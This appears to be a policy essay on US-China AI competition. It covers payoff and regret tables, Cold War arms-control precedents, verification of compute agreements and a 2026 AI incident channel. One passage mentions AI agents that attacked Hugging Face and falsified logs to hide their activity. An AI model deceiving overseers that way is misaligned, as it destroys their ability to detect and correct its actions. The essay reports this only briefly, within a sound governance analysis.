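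A source can be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. The 2024 statement shows that Xi was willing to endorse the principle in public, but not how China's nuclear command works. The last entry is the most useful for choosing between the policies in the regret table, but it is also among the least certain. An American diplomat could try to resolve that uncertainty by asking privately which kinds of inspection Beijing would consider.

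The last column helps keep analysts from holding on to outdated opinions without noticing. In another Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan recalls that Americans saw China as a copycat, dependent on Western technology, and assumed that their own lead would last. He says events have not borne this out. If an analyst had written down that a Chinese lead in some major technology would disprove the copycat view, the analyst would have had to review that view when China succeeded in electric-car batteries.

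When an indicator changes, a review is better than an automatic response. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. People also disagree about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. If Beijing moved chips to one large project, it might be racing to AGI or coping with a shortage. The analyst would have to look at other evidence before changing the profile.

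### Where the tables can mislead

The payoff table looks more exact than it is. If the offer scored 24 instead of 30 against the rival with a sacred value, its greatest regret would be 36 and pausing alone would come first. Nobody can score policies precisely enough to distinguish a 24 from a 30 here, so the officials shouldn't claim to know which of the two is safer. The finding that racing's greatest regret is the highest is firmer. A single score would have to be wrong by at least 20 points to change that, although errors of six points in four of the scores could together have the same effect.

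Officials can also test whether their reviewers would notice a false number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to assess 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. An agency could likewise falsify some of the scores in a payoff table and ask experts on China to review it. If they accept the false scores as readily as the real ones, the real scores don't reflect much knowledge.

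The table also covers only Washington and one rival. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says Washington spent about $3.3 billion on nondefence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. To slow AI down, the government would therefore need the power to stop private companies as well as cut its own spending. A score of 85 for a mutual pause assumes that it has that power and that nobody in a third country can catch up in six months. Analysts should name each missing actor and ask whether including it would change the best policy.

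Stereotypes can enter an analysis through survey data. In a survey by Kilian and colleagues, advanced AI appearing first in the United States or Europe scored 20 for impact, while its appearing first in the Asia-Pacific region scored 66. They defined that region as running from the Middle East to the Pacific islands, including Russia and India. Some respondents may have had good reasons to fear particular governments there, but a single score for the whole region can't show what those reasons were. Partly because of that score, the study's most dangerous future includes an arms race and a sudden jump in capability in an Asian country.

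Leopold Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that authoritarians "could use superintelligence for world conquest". This claim is about what they would be able to do, so an analyst who turns it into a 70% chance that China is expansionist has added that number without evidence. In the example, a 70% chance is enough to make racing the best policy. An analyst who infers that China is expansionist because it owns a powerful technology and has used force abroad would have to conclude the same about the United States.

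The probability of each type of rival may also depend on the policy. The calculation treats the rival's type as fixed, but years of American racing could strengthen the Chinese officials who want to dominate, and so raise the chance of an expansionist rival from, say, 25% to 50%. Analysts who suspect this should estimate separate probabilities for each policy, although those will be even harder to defend.

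Extreme outcomes can also distort the comparison, because a large enough imagined disaster makes any policy that avoids it look best, whether the disaster is a Chinese world empire or an escaped superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that people can justify almost any spending as precaution by pointing to a catastrophe. Officials can guard against this by removing each rival from the table in turn and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Without the expansionist, pausing alone has a greatest regret of 20 and beats the offer, whose greatest regret stays at 30. Without the rival bound by a sacred value, the offer's greatest regret falls to 15 and it wins easily. The case for offering inspections over pausing alone therefore depends heavily on how seriously Washington takes each of these two rivals.

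## What rivals can agree on while they remain rivals

The case for offering a verified pause depends on whether a rival would accept inspection and keep its word. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for four decades while preparing for war with each other, and their record is the best evidence of what enemies can agree on.

### What the superpowers promised each other

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling nuclear energy. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and dangerous nuclear plant, send inspectors anywhere and punish violators. No country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet government wanted America to destroy its bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. Whoever went first would have had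 to trust the other to follow, which is a commitment problem. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required much less. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that some collided, including in the Sea of Japan in 1967. The two navies promised to keep a safe distance, signal what they were doing and stop simulating attacks on each other. Officers met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The navies didn't have to give up any ships, and they didn't need inspectors because each crew could see how the other was behaving.

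In May 1972 the two governments also agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers and restrict missile defences, and each used satellites to count the other's sites. But the freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union also built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that it later admitted broke the treaty on missile defences. Deep cuts in deployed warheads came only after the START treaty of 1991, which let inspectors visit missile bases.

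The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned germ weapons completely but included no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed, then secretly expanded a germ weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, another of its leaders, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991.

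| Agreement | What each side would give up | How the other could check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The bomb, or secret work on one | Inspectors anywhere | Neither would go first |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres | Crews watched each other | Occasional breaches |
| Missile limits, 1972 | More launchers and defences | Satellites | More warheads per missile, an illegal radar |
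| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons | No inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |

Satellites can count missile silos, but a germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one running shopping websites. Without inspection, a promise about AI would be hard to verify, more like the germ weapons ban than the missile limits.

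### What rivals can share without helping each other compete

Rivals sometimes share technology as well as make promises. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both countries gained from preventing accidents, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets.

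AI safety research is harder to separate from competition. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the answers people prefer. This makes models both safer and more capable. Ordinary scientific cooperation has similar effects. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and in 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced a network design that greatly advanced the field.

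Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a joint project would make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They apply these questions to four kinds of work.

| Joint work | Main danger | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | A rival builds in a hidden way to fake compliance | Publish the design and reward people who find flaws |
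| Protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | A state bends the standard in its own favour | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | A rival misuses it or plants a back door | Share general testing software |
| Evaluations of dangerous skills | Test methods show how to get more out of a model | Test for false or biased answers |

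They consider verification and protocols the easier areas. Evaluations are harder because a good test has to draw out a model's full ability. For instance, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

The paper assesses the dangers of cooperation but not its benefits, so it can't show which projects are worth doing. Two governments could safely agree on the definition of an incident and still have no way to prevent one. Verification research is more likely to be useful. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. This helped both governments ratify in 1990 a treaty they had signed in 1974, which limited the size of nuclear tests.

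### Checking a promise about computing power

Suppose two governments agree that companies must test every powerful model for dangerous skills before releasing it widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, splits the job of checking compliance into two parts. Each government has to confirm that the other's declared data centres did what their owners claim, and that the other has no hidden ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

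Checking a declared data centre is partly bookkeeping. A site with 10,000 chips can do 300,000 chip-days of work in a 30-day month. If power meters suggest that all the chips were busy and the declared jobs account for only 250,000 chip-days, the owner has to explain the other 50,000. Inspectors can also rerun parts of a declared job on a computer that both sides trust and see whether they get the same result.

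Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to detect violations of an agreement. Chips could keep secure logs of their work. Devices that both sides have examined could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Employees could report violations confidentially or answer inspectors' questions, and intelligence agencies would keep watching. If each source had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, the six would together expose 88% of violations. The last three, which depend on people, would expose 66% without the others.

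Only those three could be ready soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers solve a long list of problems. Evidence from people also depends on the country, because a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would risk far more than an American one.

Later research addresses parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for both sides to check, but it doesn't deal with hidden data centres. Large training runs use a lot of power, which might reveal them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false alarm rate.

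The false-alarm rate matters because most sites will probably be honest. Suppose 2 of 200 large data centres are cheating, and a monitor flags 90% of cheating sites and 5% of honest ones. On average it will flag 1.8 cheating sites and 9.9 honest ones, so only about 15% of flagged sites will be cheating. A government that already expected its rival to cheat might act on an alarm without waiting for a second source of evidence.

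Even a perfect count of specialised AI chips could fail to reveal a violation, because someone might be able to break an agreement with ordinary consumer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers ways to track specialised chips and leaves that possibility open. It also sets aside objections about sovereignty, which would matter most to a government that refuses to let foreigners decide what AI it may build.

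Better algorithms could also get around a limit on chips, much as extra warheads got around the limit on launchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt would therefore have to cover algorithms and data too. He lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

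### Trading knowledge for restraint

Verification shows whether a rival is keeping a promise, but the rival also needs a reason to make one. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a bargain like the one behind the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

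When the prize for winning is large, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example shows why. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. Doing research lowers a side's payoff by 10, and if the laggard races, its accidents lower each side's payoff by another 5. Under the bargain, only the leader does research, and it shares knowledge that raises the laggard's payoff by 15 and lowers its own by 15.

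Under the bargain, the leader gets 75 and the laggard gets 15. If they race instead and the laggard wins with probability p, the leader expects 85 − 100p and the laggard expects 100p − 15. The leader therefore prefers the bargain only if p is above 10%, since below that it is so likely to win that it has too little reason to share. The laggard prefers the bargain only if p is below 30%, since above that it has nearly caught up and has too little reason to stop.

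Sharing knowledge with a laggard can work where paying it to stop racing would fail. If the leader only paid, its advantage would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the bargain. Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

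Hostility shrinks the range of odds at which a bargain is possible. If each side's payoff from losing is −100 instead of 0, the leader offers a bargain if the laggard's chance of winning is above 5%, but the laggard accepts only if that chance is below 15%. Even after a successful bargain, the leader is free to build AGI and may lose control of it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to early drafts that restrained them and offered nothing in return, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Civilian help can also spread weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied.

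An international agency could also share safety methods. Rendall and colleagues think sharing them would show that a state wants to avoid a race, and that other states would probably adopt a good method for controlling AI if one state found and shared it. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that making a risky technology safer can increase the total danger, because governments may then deploy versions they would have rejected before.

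This can happen under the break-even rule. Suppose a government can build a cautious system with a 2% risk of catastrophe or a fast one with a 30% risk, and the fast one adds 20 points to its chance of a safe win. With an enmity of 0.25, the government accepts at most 6.7 points of extra risk for that gain, so it builds the cautious system. An agency then shares a method that cuts the fast system's risk to 8%. If the gain stays the same, the government switches to the fast system, because the extra risk is now only 6 points, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to 8%.

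A government with an enmity of 0.75 would have built the fast system anyway, so the same method lowers its risk from 30% to 8%. Sharing a modest safety improvement therefore helps most between rivals who are already taking large risks. Between more moderate rivals, the agency would need either a method good enough to make the fast system as safe as the cautious one, or a limit on what governments deploy.

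### Washington and Beijing in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

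After the presidents' next summit, in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except for the name of the talks. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Adopting it would have been a small symbolic concession, but China kept the usual name in its statement.

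In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues consider testing one of the harder areas to share. They think general procedures would be fairly safe to exchange, but methods for drawing out a model's hacking skills would not.

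On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule is the opposite of Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader trades technology for restraint. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might be able to replace some blanket bans with narrower limits if they could verify how buyers use exported chips.

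Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement as separate from the competition and said American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

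The Chinese account is less specific. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention an understanding about military decisions, and it quotes a Chinese scholar who wanted Washington to deal with the friction caused by the chip rule. The claim of a military agreement therefore rests on Bessent's word, but the omission doesn't prove him wrong, because an official statement might leave out a private understanding.

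Bessent also varied his wording, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

The two militaries have made more routine progress. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 3 December 2026) reports that their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. They were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy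 chief, denied that Washington was trying to strangle China or change its regime, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The presidents planned to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel can do

The AI incident channel most resembles the Incidents at Sea agreement. It could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but the governments have announced no limits on how large a model either country trains or how quickly it improves one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that these results may be close to the most the relationship allows at present, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

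The channel still needs rules about what to report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects it to cover accidents that cause serious harm, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, who also wrote the Cairo Review essay on chip controls, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. According to GCSP's commentary, New York's law gives companies about 72 hours to report, which may be too slow if a hospital has lost power and its government is deciding whether to retaliate.

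A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If similar agents attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might discover the attack before Washington knew that an American system was responsible.

The value of a call also depends on whether the other side believes it. Suppose an American AI system shuts down a hospital in Shanghai and Beijing sees a 30% chance that Washington ordered the attack. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Beijing thinks Washington would make this call after 90% of real accidents but only 50% of deliberate attacks, its estimate falls from 30% to 19%. If Beijing thinks Washington would be equally likely to call either way, the estimate stays at 30%. Washington could make the call more convincing by handing over the system's logs, but the logs might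 reveal how the system works.

### Smaller powers and the United Nations

Other governments have their own reasons to want an agreement. GCSP's commentary reports that India and many poorer countries care most about who gets access to the best models. South Korea and Brazil have passed AI laws, and the EU and the United Arab Emirates have frameworks for advanced systems. According to the commentary, these governments share concerns about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and AI that its operators can't control.

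Some of their rules are also similar. South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ computing operations to identify the most powerful systems. This could make an agreement easier to write, but the commentary overstates how far the rules have converged. Countries with the same threshold can impose very different duties on systems above it. The American framework for testing before release, for example, is voluntary. The commentary also takes its four concerns and its recommendations from a think tank's report that it promotes.

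A deal between Washington and Beijing could also hurt smaller powers. If the two governments agreed to stop publishing the weights of advanced models, countries that rely on free Chinese models would lose access to newer ones. Those countries would have the same complaint as the states without nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and they could ask for cheap access to supervised models in return. They have some bargaining power, because a developer that wants to evade a Chinese or American limit needs a data centre in another country.

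These countries can make such demands at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military AI. The panel can help governments agree on the evidence, but it cannot inspect data centres. In September a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In July China had proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. Smaller states may therefore have to choose between forums as well as suppliers.

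### Would an agreement only help a cheat?

Critics argue that an agreement helps a side that breaks it by restraining the side that keeps it. Journalists, courts and unhappy employees watch American AI companies, whereas the Chinese government could order a company to keep a project secret. The Soviet germ weapons programme is strong evidence for this view, since it continued for years after the Soviet Union promised not to have one.

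How much one side gains by cheating on an agreement depends on what the other side gives up by complying. President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so the United States gave up little that it still wanted by joining. Similarly, if China hid an accident instead of reporting it through the incident channel, the United States would usually be no worse off than if the channel did not exist.

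A six-month pause is riskier because the side that honors it loses part of its lead if the other side cheats. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance each month of exposing a secret Chinese project, and American companies resume work as soon as they do. If China starts four months behind, it has a 13% chance of keeping the project secret long enough to catch up. A nine-month lead would outlast the pause even if inspectors found nothing, so inspection that is good enough for a leader that far ahead may be too weak for one with a four-month lead.

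Secrecy makes restraint harder even if nobody is cheating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies find it harder to slow down when they can hide what their systems can do. Inspection can be enough in a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it were confident the other would too. But if one side would rather race whatever the other does, inspection has to be combined with a penalty or reward large enough to change that side's mind.

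Refusing an agreement wouldn't stop a secret Chinese programme either. China could run it with no inspectors looking for it, and American companies would still have to decide how much safety work to skip. If no lead ever feels large enough, as Qian fears, Washington might reject even a pause that would be safe for the United States.

Beijing has its own reasons to doubt American promises. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A Chinese official considering a pause therefore has to ask whether the next American president would honour it, which data centre inspections cannot establish.
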